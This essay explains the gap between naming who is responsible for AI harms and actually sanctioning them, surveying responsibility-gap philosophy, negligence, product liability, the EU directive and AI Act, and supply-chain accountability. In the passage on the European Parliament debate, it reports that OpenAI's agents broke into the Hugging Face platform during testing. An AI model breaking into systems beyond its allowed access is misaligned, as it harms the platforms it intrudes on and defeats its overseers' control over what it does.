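# Why identifying who is responsible for an AI harm differs from being able to sanction them

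## From naming a responsible party to imposing a sanction

A legal system can establish who is responsible for a harm without ever making that party pay or be punished for it. When artificial intelligence (AI) causes a harm, somebody has to work out which person or firm is answerable, bring that party before a court or regulator with power over it, prove the case, and then make the resulting order take effect. A *responsible party* is the person or organisation answerable for a harm under a moral argument or a legal rule. A *sanction* is a consequence that actually reaches that party, such as damages paid, a fine collected, an order obeyed, a licence lost or a prison term served. The *enforcement gap* is the difference between the consequences that the law prescribes, or that officials announce, and those that take effect.

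Suppose a small firm sells hospitals a program that calculates drug doses. The firm sends out an update without running a test its engineers had asked for, and over one weekend the program returns doses ten times too high. Eleven patients die. Within a month the firm publishes an account of the error, and nobody among the hospitals, the families or the firm's staff disputes that the firm is at fault. But its office and bank accounts are in another country, and it ignores the families' lawsuit. The court awards the families $100 million. Two years later they have received nothing, the hospitals have bought a different program, and the firm's founders are selling the original program elsewhere.

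### Responsibility, liability and accountability

The word "responsible" covers several relations between an agent and an outcome, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished in 1968. *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) builds on his distinctions. Causal responsibility is only the link between an agent's action and its result, so a robot can have it as easily as a person. Blame, which Danaher calls moral or legal responsibility, also requires that the agent had the right mental capacities and exercised them at the time. Liability is the burden that follows, either a duty to compensate the victim or a duty to undergo punishment. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian has all of these at once, which is why everyday speech seldom separates them. Role responsibility, another kind that philosophers have listed since Hart, comes with a position before anything goes wrong,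 such as a pharmacist's duty to check prescriptions or the dosing firm's duty to test its updates.

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and defend its conduct, the forum can ask questions and reach a verdict, and the actor may suffer consequences. Bovens points out that French, German and Japanese, among others, have no exact equivalent of the English word and do not distinguish accountability from responsibility.

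Scholars disagree about whether accountability must include consequences, and some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. A minister whom parliament questions and then clears has still been accountable, because parliament could have imposed a sanction. Bovens also prefers the broader term "consequences" to "sanctions", since an ombudsman may have no power to punish and yet secure redress, and since losing a reputation can hurt as much as a fine. After allegations of nepotism, the former European commissioner Edith Cresson lost her public standing and her career through publicity alone.

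By this standard the dosing firm's published account is only transparency. It is harder to say whether the court that awarded $100 million made the firm accountable, because it could pass judgment but could not make the firm explain itself or pay. Bovens allows for a forum that judges and leaves the consequences to others, as auditors expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. Somebody must still be able to impose those consequences, however. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who counts "building and applying capabilities for sanctioning inappropriate conduct" among the tasks of accountability. When a consequence is possible on paper but hopeless in practice, a probability describes it better than a yes-or-no definition does.

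### When no one is fairly answerable

A harm can go unsanctioned because no one can fairly be held responsible for it, because someone is responsible but nobody knows who, or because people know who is responsible but have no way to sanction them. Philosophers writing about AI have mostly debated whether the first case ever occurs.

The argument in *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from control. People can fairly be held responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among suitable alternatives. The operating manual for an ordinary machine specifies what the machine will do, which transfers control, and with it responsibility, from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle in the normal way is solely to blame, but if the candle explodes, the maker is to blame.

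Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine keeps learning after its sale. Matthias imagines an office elevator that has adapted to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who misses an important meeting as a result. He also imagines a robot dog that gallops because it has learned that this saves its battery, and runs into a child. The manufacturer could not have predicted either event, and the owner did nothing wrong. Engineers cannot remove such errors by testing, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors to learn. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which is not realistic, or face a *responsibility gap*, a class of harms for which no human is fairly answerable.

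Much of Matthias's argument depends on systems that keep learning after release. A model whose parameters stay fixed does not quite fit this case, although its developer cannot foresee every output either. Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, and much of the later progress has come from separating them.

Danaher separates compensation from punishment. A lawsuit for carelessness often turns on whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury, so if a machine was unpredictable, no one may have to pay its victim. Legislators can fix this by imposing *strict liability* (liability without proof of carelessness), making one party answer for the acts of another, or paying victims from a public insurance fund. Punishment is harder to arrange. Experiments suggest that people want to punish in proportion to blame, and Danaher argues that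 retributive blame requires intent, recklessness or at least gross negligence. Programmers do not meet that standard if their system learned to do something they neither intended nor recklessly risked, and any remaining blame is spread thinly across a large team. Danaher calls the result a *retribution gap*. One danger is that an angry public will find scapegoats.

Danaher admits that a strict believer in retribution need not be troubled, since on these assumptions nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) uses a similar idea to challenge the whole debate, and *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarizes Tigard's argument as a dilemma. If we can trace what the machine did to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If we cannot, then no one was a fitting target, and it was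 a mistake to demand one. This argument is a good answer to the feeling that something is morally missing, but it does little for a person who needs someone to pay their hospital bill, whether or not anyone deserves to pay it.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks where responsibility gaps are supposed to occur, without denying that they may exist. In one example, an engineer sends out an autonomous vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, without trying to foresee the risks, and it injures bystanders. The vehicle's autonomy plainly does not excuse her. So a gap can occur only where nobody was careless or malicious, and those who believe in gaps still have to explain what careful conduct would deserve blame if the machine's autonomy did not excuse it.

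The same point addresses the worry that responsibility gaps would remove people's reasons to take care. Königs lists three deterrents (blame, the duty to pay damages, and punishment), all of which remain available against anyone who acts carelessly. Königs adds that a duty to pay may not require blame. If so, whether a victim gets paid need not depend on the philosophical dispute. Some disagreement remains, because Danaher thinks mere negligence is not enough to justify retributive blame. On that view, there are cases in which a firm ought to pay but nobody ought to go to prison.

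Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, reply that the missing knowledge and control are a distraction, since cognitive science shows that humans have similarly limited knowledge of and control over their own conduct. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few. Kiener starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of their own. The driver deserves no blame but still owes the parents an answer, because driving carries an obligation to guard against this kind of harm and the driver caused it.

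When an AI system goes wrong, many people can meet the same two conditions of having caused a harm and having had an obligation to guard against it. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer has written software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear but occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for clear road, and the owner has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither choice alone would have caused the crash, but both people must answer for it. With dozens of contributors, it becomes impractical to call everyone to account and arbitrary to pick out a few. Having too many answerable people can therefore lead to no one being held to account, just as having too few can. The argument does not show that all these people should be liable, because Kiener's kind of responsibility is a duty to explain oneself, which is much weaker than a duty to pay.

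In a later paper, Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps. When a doctor has one ventilator and two patients, any choice leaves a moral stain, and handing the decision to a machine may spare people a burden that does them no good. Little of this applies to the dosing firm, which skipped a test that its engineers had asked for. None of these writers would hesitate to find it answerable.

### Answerable but unknown, or known and out of reach

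Someone who uses a free program to clone a voice and trick a pensioner out of her savings has committed ordinary fraud, but the police may have no idea who made the call. In other cases, all the suspects are known, but investigators lack the evidence to tell which of them is responsible, because the firms that hold the test records and system logs have the most to lose from disclosing them.

Courts have an old procedure for dealing with people they cannot find. In an action *in rem* ("against a thing"), the claimant proceeds against an object instead of its owner, as the United States did in 1828 against 422 casks of wine. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that such a case gives the court authority to decide who may possess the casks, without assigning them any responsibility. The ruling binds everyone with an interest in the casks,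 including people who never appeared in court. The procedure requires an object within the court's territory, which makes it hard to use against software. People in fifty countries may hold identical copies of a program, and seizing one copy does not affect the others.

A party that everyone can identify as responsible may still be beyond sanction for several reasons. *Jurisdiction*, a state's power over a person, includes the power to make rules for them, to try them, and to enforce orders against them. A state may have the first power without the other two. A court may also have full power over a firm but find that it broke no rule. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found that most initiatives for managing AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. A court cannot penalise a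 firm merely for dropping a voluntary practice. Even if a court rules against a firm, officials abroad may refuse to enforce the judgment, or may enforce it and find the firm's account empty.

### The parties, and what each sanction needs

An AI product often passes through several firms before it reaches the people it injures. The *developer* trains the model, the *integrator* builds it into a product, and the *deployer* puts the product to use. If the dosing firm had licensed its model from a larger company, that company would be the developer, the dosing firm the integrator and the hospitals the deployers. One firm can fill all three roles. People inside each firm have duties too. For an autonomous vehicle, Kiener lists the engineers who build in fail-safes, the testers who simulate rare situations, the designers who decide what the driver sees, outside safety consultants, and the executives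 who decide how much safety is worth to the business. Regulatory officials and the vehicle's users also have obligations.

The AI system does not belong on this list. According to Alexander and colleagues, every legal system that has ruled on the matter classifies AI systems as objects, which hold no rights and owe no duties. Responsibility for what an object does falls on a person, or the event counts as an act of God. A judgment against the program would also be useless to the families, because a program owns nothing.

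The kind of sanction determines which of these parties it can affect. Damages and fines require assets that officials can find and seize. Prison requires a person who is in custody or in a country willing to extradite them. A company cannot be imprisoned, and Danaher recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis the public wanted individual bankers punished, not just their companies fined or dissolved. Revoking a licence works on a party that needs it, and closing a market works on a party that wants to sell there. These last two sanctions might not affect the dosing firm's founders, who had already moved on.

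An order to correct or withdraw a system works only if the party that receives it controls the system. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can comply the same day. The developer of an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, may be willing to comply but have no means of doing so. Bad publicity requires only an audience whose opinion matters to the party, so it works across borders more easily than court enforcement does, but it has little effect on a firm that can change its name.

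Because sanctions have different requirements, a party may be safe from one but exposed to another. A start-up with no money can still lose a licence it depends on. A rich developer with a subsidiary in the country may be able to pay a fine easily but unable to recall its model.

### The steps as a product of probabilities

For sanctions in money, the whole path can go into one line. Each probability is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the steps before it have succeeded:

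Expected sanction = P(identified) × P(a court has power) × P(found liable) × P(order enforced) × the smaller of damages and reachable assets

The last term is the smaller of the two sums because nobody can collect more than the defendant has. Failure to identify the responsible party lowers the first probability, while inability to reach a known party lowers one or more of the others. A real responsibility gap would lower the probability of a finding of liability, which legislators raise when they adopt strict liability.

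Before any accident, a firm like the one in the example might face the following odds, which are invented and describe no real firm or country. The chance that victims identify the firm is 0.9, the chance that a court then has power over it is 0.6, the chance that the court finds it liable is 0.5, and the chance that someone enforces the order is 0.4. Damages would be $100 million, but only $30 million of the firm's assets are within reach. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.108, so the firm's average loss would be 0.108 × $30 million, or $3.24 million. This average combines about an 11 per cent chance of losing the $30 million with an 89 per cent chance of losing nothing.

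Changing one term at a time, with the others left as they were, gives the following.

| Change | Expected sanction |
|---|---|
| None | $3.24m |
| Identification becomes certain (0.9 to 1) | $3.60m |
| A court certainly has power (0.6 to 1) | $5.40m |
| A finding of liability becomes certain (0.5 to 1) | $6.48m |
| The chance of enforcement doubles (0.4 to 0.8) | $6.48m |
| Reachable assets rise from $30m to $100m | $10.80m |
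| Damages rise from $100m to $200m | $3.24m |

Perfect identification would raise the firm's expected loss by about 11 per cent, while doubling the chance of enforcement would double it. Because the probabilities are multiplied together, a 10 per cent increase in any of them has the same effect, but identification is already at 0.9 and can rise only slightly. Doubling the damages would add nothing, since the firm could not pay the original sum. Even if all four probabilities were 1, the families would collect $30 million out of $100 million, and a firm that can lose only $30 million has less reason to prevent a $100 million harm.

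The ranking would be different in other cases. For the anonymous caller with the cloned voice, the chance of identification might be 0.05. If everything else stayed the same, the expected sanction would be $180,000, and certain identification would multiply it by twenty. Rules that help investigators trace the users of AI systems could therefore raise the expected sanction greatly in that case but hardly at all for the dosing firm.

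Most of what the formula omits makes matters worse for the victim. Multiplying conditional probabilities does not require the steps to be independent, but it does assume that someone attempts each one, and lawyers consider the later steps before they sue. Once the families know who the firm is, their expected recovery is $3.6 million. If the lawsuit would cost them $4 million, they will not bring it, and the expected sanction is zero. Delay also reduces the value of any recovery. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a payment worth $3.24 million on average that arrives eight years later is worth about $2.2 million today. A firm that expects a judgment may also move its money, which shrinks the last term while the families are still working on the second.

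## Whom the law holds responsible for AI harm

Whether a court finds a defendant liable depends on the legal rule the victim relies on, because each rule covers different parties and requires different proof. An injured person can usually claim against someone who was careless, the maker of a defective product, or the employer of whoever did the damage. Regulators can also enforce duties that apply even if no one is harmed.

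### Carelessness, and employers who answer for their staff

A victim can sue any firm in the chain for *negligence*. They have to prove that the firm owed them a duty of reasonable care, that it failed to take that care, and that the failure caused their injury. Most of the argument is about whether the firm took reasonable care. American judges sometimes apply a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a firm is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. If more testing of a program would cost $40,000 and cut the chance of a $10 million harm by one percentage point, it would prevent $100,000 of harm on average, so skipping it would be careless.

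*Your AI Breaks It?*, a 2024 essay by the law professor Weil, argues that courts rarely apply this test to the decisions that matter most. When the driver of a large SUV runs someone over, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the driver needed so large a vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers the same way, asking whether they ran the standard tests but not whether they should have released a model they did not understand. If a developer ran those tests and a criminal then bypassed the safeguards and used the model for a huge internet scam, Weil thinks the developer would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

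The victim must also show that the harm was foreseeable to the firm they are suing, but often no single firm has all the relevant knowledge. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, while customers know how they use the models but may never hear about the failures.

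*Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, however careful the employer was. The victim must prove that the employee did wrong. A program owes no duties and so cannot breach one, which means a hospital is vicariously liable for a nurse who ignores an alarm but not for the software that raised it. Lawyers could compare an AI agent to an employee or to a tool, but Reed and colleagues note that responsibility for agents and machines still depends on what was foreseeable and what precautions were available. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously, though the victim must still prove the rest of the case.

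### Is a chatbot a product?

*Product liability* focuses on the product rather than the maker's conduct. American courts recognise manufacturing defects, where one unit departs from its intended design, such as a bottle that leaves the factory cracked. They also recognise design defects, where a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and warning defects, where better instructions would have done so. The maker's care is irrelevant only for manufacturing defects. Copies of a program are normally identical, so claims about software are nearly always about design or warnings, and in practice they are much like negligence claims.

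Whether these rules apply to chatbots is disputed, because American product law developed around physical goods. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled on a suit by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick mushrooms to eat. The court refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product, but suggested that software that fails to do its job might be different. An injured user would therefore want a chatbot treated as faulty software, while the company running it would want its output treated like the ideas in a book.

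Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed the product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also kept Google in the case, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed these rulings.

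Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Without such a statute, who is responsible depends on each state's case law.

### The European directive

The European Union has settled the same question by legislation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) treats software as a product whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud. It covers products that go on the EU market after 8 December 2026, a date that the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial update makes a product legally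 new, so a chatbot already on sale could come under the new rules.

Developers of software, including providers of AI systems, count as manufacturers, as does a firm that puts its own name on someone else's product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a long list of warnings does not make a dangerous design safe. One factor in judging whether a product is defective is its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. The manufacturer would therefore be liable to the victims in Matthias's elevator and robot dog cases, at least where the directive covers the kind of harm. The child whom the dog knocked over would have a claim, but the executive who missed a meeting would not.

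The new directive may not cover a chatbot's bad advice, because its preamble excludes "information", such as the content of an e-book, from the meaning of a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a reader who had left grated horseradish on her skin for hours because a newspaper's health column said hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A medical chatbot's maker could rely on this case. That argument would probably fail, since the chatbot's purpose is to give sound answers, whereas the newspaper would have been the same object with or without the health tip, but no court has yet had to decide the question.

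If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the makers of the component and the finished product have *joint and several liability*, meaning the victim may collect the entire sum from either. The firms can then divide the cost between themselves, and a small software company may agree in advance with its customer that the customer will not seek reimbursement from it. Neither such an agreement nor any other contract term or national cap limits what the victim can recover. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive also allows claims against importers and others within the EU.

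Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by proving that the defect arose after the product left its hands. The European Parliament and Council removed this defence where the defect comes from software that remains within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. Its liability is not reduced if hackers exploited a weakness that made the product defective. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it back on the market becomes a manufacturer itself.

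The victim still bears the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the link between them, but gets a good deal of help:

| What the victim shows | What the court then does |
|---|---|
| Enough facts to make the claim plausible | Orders the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets |
| The defendant has not disclosed it | Presumes a defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Presumes a defect |
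| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | Presumes a defect |
| A defect, and harm of the kind it typically causes | Presumes the causal link |
| Excessive technical difficulty in proving a point, and that the point is likely | Presumes the defect, the causal link or both |

The last row matters most for AI, because a claimant does not have to explain how the system works, or even which of its features make the proof difficult. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability under the development-risk defence by proving that the best scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. This exception could be large for AI, since makers often cannot explain their systems' behaviour, but a manufacturer that knows its model sometimes gives wrong answers can hardly claim that those errors were undiscoverable.

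National laws will differ on some of this. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) found that Finland's draft had no development-risk defence, while Germany, Denmark and seven other countries were keeping theirs. Denmark's draft lets judges order a defendant to compile new documents. Finland's lets them order only existing evidence and rules out fines for defendants who refuse, so the main pressure to comply is the presumption of a defect.

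Victims can use these rules only once they are in national law, because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), another law firm's survey from about August, counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished too. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that the Bundestag passed its law on 8 October and that it was published in the official gazette on 27 October. Five days before the deadline, Austria had a ministry draft but no government bill. Where a state is late, its judges must interpret existing law as closely in line with the directive as the wording allows, and a victim who loses out may be able to sue the state.

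Under the directive, only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. Lost money, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not qualify on their own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its customer to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A firm that sells such an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures somebody, but the directive does not require it to repay money the agent loses.

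### Provider, deployer and the liability law that never came

The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead imposes duties in advance and leaves regulators to enforce them. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A provider may therefore be a developer or an integrator, while the deployer is, as before, the firm that uses the system. For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and have the system assessed before sale. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs.

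Anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or turns an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. The original provider then no longer holds that role for that system, but it generally has to give the new provider the information it needs. The threshold is higher for general-purpose models. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, a firm that modifies such a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which is far more than ordinary customisation takes.

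The Commission has also tried to settle who is responsible inside a firm. Under its code of practice for general-purpose models, providers assign duties for systemic risk. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital department, lists these duties as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. An investigator can use a firm's allocation of duties to find out who decided what, but the allocation does not make the people assigned those duties personally liable.

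A fine under the Act goes to public funds, and the Act gives the injured person no right to damages. The Act can still help them indirectly, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can trigger the presumption of a defect under the product directive. That help will come later than planned, because a package of amendments delayed a core part of the Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

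In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Courts could also have presumed that a firm's proven fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The withdrawal most hurt people the product directive does not cover, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased screening program. They have to rely on national law, often with the ordinary burden of proof.

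The European Parliament debated reviving the withdrawn proposal in October 2026. Socialists and Greens called the withdrawal a mistake. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the amendments, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But the Act deals with prevention, so her reply does not address people who want compensation. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants new rules to cover testing and development too, which would fill a gap. OpenAI's agents were in testing when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, and Hugging Face, as a company, can claim nothing under the product directive.

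### Strict liability for frontier developers

Weil would impose strict liability on the developers of the most advanced models. The law already imposes it on people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger, because these activities are dangerous even when done carefully. Courts could extend strict liability to frontier AI without new legislation. A bill that reached the Rhode Island Senate in 2025 would similarly make a developer strictly liable to people who were not using its model, when the model does something that would be a legal wrong if a human did it.

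A hypothetical example shows the economic case for strict liability. A developer expects to earn $50 million from releasing a model that, even with all reasonable precautions, would cause $80 million of harm on average. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing because it took those precautions, so it releases the model. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm and expects to lose $30 million, so it withholds the model. Weil thinks withholding it is the right result, and adds that developers know the risks of their own systems better than any regulator does.

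Critics say that the approach would hold back innovation. Weil replies that where the benefits exceed the risks, customers will pay enough to cover the liability, so releases would continue at about the same pace. This argument holds only for benefits that are reflected in the price. If a model causes $80 million of harm, and brings $50 million of benefits that are reflected in its price and $60 million to people who never pay the developer, strict liability blocks its release even though the total benefit is $110 million. Weil acknowledges a similar problem with safety research, whose benefits spread to competitors, and suggests prizes and subsidies for it. Nobody has a good measure of the uncaptured benefits or of the harms, so it isn't possible to calculate whether strict liability would block worthwhile releases of real models.

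The legal category also fits awkwardly. American courts usually reserve it for activities that are not in common use and that carry a serious risk of physical harm despite care. Millions of people use chatbots every day, but very few firms train frontier models, so much depends on which of these a court treats as the activity. Financial scams, which Weil uses to show the weakness of negligence, are not physical harm. Reed and colleagues, writing about regulation, argue that placing every obligation on one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. This objection has less force against a rule meant to put a price on risk, because a developer can charge more to customers who use its model dangerously.

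Weil concedes that strict liability does little about harms with long chains of causation, such as election interference, and that developers might move to countries with weaker rules. A court also cannot collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer, so Weil would add punitive damages after near misses.

### A medical chatbot built on another firm's model

Suppose a developer rents out access to a general-purpose language model. The developer has run the usual tests and warns in its documentation that the model can make mistakes about medicines. An integrator turns the model into a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their drugs. In the integrator's trial, the chatbot misses one in fifty dangerous drug combinations. A check against a standard database would catch most of the missed combinations, but the integrator leaves it out to save time. A hospital puts the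 chatbot on its website and assigns a nurse to read any conversation it flags.

A woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks the chatbot whether she can have ibuprofen for a sore knee, and it tells her that she can. The chatbot flags the conversation, but the nurse does not read it. Three days later the woman is in intensive care with internal bleeding. Her losses come to €400,000.

| Route | Developer | Integrator | Hospital |
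|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Probably not liable | Liable | Liable if it should have tested the chatbot first |
| Vicarious liability | Not liable | Liable for its careless engineers | Liable for the nurse |
| US product liability | Liable only if the model itself is defective or it helped build the chatbot | Liable if the court treats the chatbot as a product | Usually not liable |
| EU product directive | Liable if a defect in the model made the chatbot defective | Liable | Normally not liable |
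| AI Act (fines only) | Duties as provider of the model | Duties as provider of the chatbot, if high-risk | Duties as deployer |
| Weil's proposal | Possibly liable | Outside the proposal | Outside the proposal |

The integrator is the easiest target because of its trial. In the United States, she could offer the missing database check as the alternative design. In the EU, she could ask the court to order disclosure of the trial results, and if the integrator refused, the court would presume a defect. Because bleeding is the expected result of a missed interaction between these drugs, the court would also presume causation. She could collect the whole €400,000 from the integrator or, if the model was also defective, from the developer, which would no doubt argue that the integrator's design was to blame.

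Small changes to the facts would greatly change the hospital's legal responsibility. If it had named the chatbot after itself, it would be presenting itself as the manufacturer under the product directive, and it would owe the patient compensation without any proof of carelessness. If it had bought a tool for booking appointments and rewritten the instructions so that the tool gave advice on drugs, it could become both a manufacturer under the directive and a provider under the AI Act. A hospital manager might make either change quickly, without thinking of it as a legal decision.

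Weil's proposal might not make the developer strictly liable. Its rule covers harms that come from whatever makes the activity abnormally dangerous, and a court might see a wrong answer about ibuprofen as the ordinary failure of an information service. Rhode Island's bill would not help the woman who received that answer either, because she was using the chatbot herself.

### A defendant who appears, pays and keeps control

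Each row of the table ends with a finding against somebody. If the integrator never answers the claim, the patient may find it easier to win that finding, since the court presumes a defect when a defendant withholds evidence. She then has a €400,000 judgment against a firm that ignored the proceedings. Weil admits that courts may struggle to enforce such judgments against a developer with few assets in the country where the injury happened. The European Parliament and Council expected some liable firms to be insolvent or closed by the time victims reached them. The directive allows, but does not require, member states to set up compensation schemes for those cases.

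The AI Act and the directive's duties after sale separately assume that the responsible party controls the system. If the integrator gave the hospital a copy of the chatbot to run on its own computers and then went out of business, the chatbot will keep answering questions about warfarin until someone at the hospital switches it off. The patient can still bring claims against the hospital, for its own carelessness or the nurse's, and against the developer, which ran the usual tests and warned its customers.

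## Supply chains in which every firm can point to another

The patient who bled after taking ibuprofen was relying on more firms than the three she could name. Suppose the developer had trained its model on sample questions and answers bought from a data supplier, whose workers approved answers about painkillers without considering blood thinners. A cloud company hosted the model and replaced the version the integrator had tested with a newer one. The integrator had told the model to keep its answers short and reassuring, and the hospital had added an instruction not to send people to the emergency department over minor pain.

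| Firm | Its part in the wrong answer | Whom it deals with |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Approved examples that ignored blood thinners | Developer |
| Developer | Trained the model on the examples | Data supplier, cloud host |
| Cloud host | Replaced the tested version | Developer, integrator |
| Integrator | Asked for short, reassuring answers and left out the database check | Cloud host, hospital |
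| Hospital | Discouraged emergency visits for minor pain | Integrator, patient |

Any of these choices might have been harmless without the others, so every firm has some grounds for blaming the rest.

### What each firm can see

Cobbe, Veale and Singh's *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) uses the term *accountability horizon* for the point beyond which a firm cannot see its own supply chain. A firm generally knows its direct partners, and perhaps their partners, but little about firms further along. In a chain that ends at a hospital, the data supplier does not know the hospital is there, and the hospital cannot inspect the training examples. The firms that know how a model was made seldom know how it is used, so Cobbe and colleagues doubt that laws built on risk assessment, such as the AI Act, suit these chains.

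The instructions that firms give a model are a simple example. The integrator and the hospital each add instructions to the model's input, and according to *Position is Power* (2025), each can see only its own. A hospital manager who reread the hospital's instructions after the accident would find nothing wrong with them.

Reed and colleagues give several reasons why firms further down the chain do not learn of a risk. Suppliers may keep it confidential or not realise they have created it, and some risks appear only when one firm's technology is combined with another's. A court can make a supplier hand over confidential documents, but those documents will not reveal a risk that nobody knew about. The patient's lawyers could obtain every document in the chain and still find no record that anyone had tested the short answers, the new version and the hospital's instruction together.

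An expert could run that test afterwards if the cloud company has kept both versions of the model. Suppose the expert puts 1,000 similar questions to the chatbot and gets 20 dangerous answers. Without the integrator's instruction there are 6, with the older version of the model there are 11, and without the hospital's instruction there are 15. Undoing these choices one at a time therefore removes 14, 9 and 5 dangerous answers. These add up to 28 rather than 20 because some dangerous answers occur only when two of the choices are combined, so undoing either one removes them. A judge could use figures like these, which are invented, to see whose choice mattered most, but not to divide the blame into percentages.

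It may not even be clear which system to test. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a chain can change from one use to the next, because what the user enters can affect which service receives the data. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that different inputs or systems can lead to the same output, so a wrong answer is little help in tracing its origin.

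### Engineers who expect someone else to deal with it

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most accepted that AI could cause harm but thought preventing it was somebody else's job, usually at another point in the chain. One researcher compared his work to making the equipment that makes pipe, which a customer then turns into gun barrels. An engineer who had built a demonstration of machine translation did not take full responsibility for the open-source framework underneath it. He expected the next engineer to know about biased translations, and thought the client who put the service to use was ultimately responsible.

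These attitudes partly reflect good engineering practice. Programmers divide large systems into modules so that someone working on one part can ignore the details of the others, which makes the work faster and errors easier to repair. But the habit can extend to ignoring the people the finished system affects. Some interviewees also had more influence than they first suggested. One company had cancelled a contract after press reports that the customer was using its software unethically. When an engineer and her team were asked to build a system to track garment workers, they gave the project low priority until the client went away.

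Growth makes such control harder. At a firm that builds virtual-reality software for defence clients, the technical lead said that staff had met most customers in person but could not keep doing so as the firm grew. So firms cannot trace the chain further partly because checking costs money. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that AI providers could check who their customers are and what they intend, as banks do, though this would reveal only a step or two of the chain.

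Twenty-seven interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, and a firm's legal duties do not depend on whether its engineers feel responsible. But the engineers' attitudes affect what evidence exists. If the developer's engineers think testing for drug interactions is the integrator's job, and the integrator's engineers assume the developer has already done it, neither firm will have test results for the patient's lawyers to request.

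### Mapping who supplies whom

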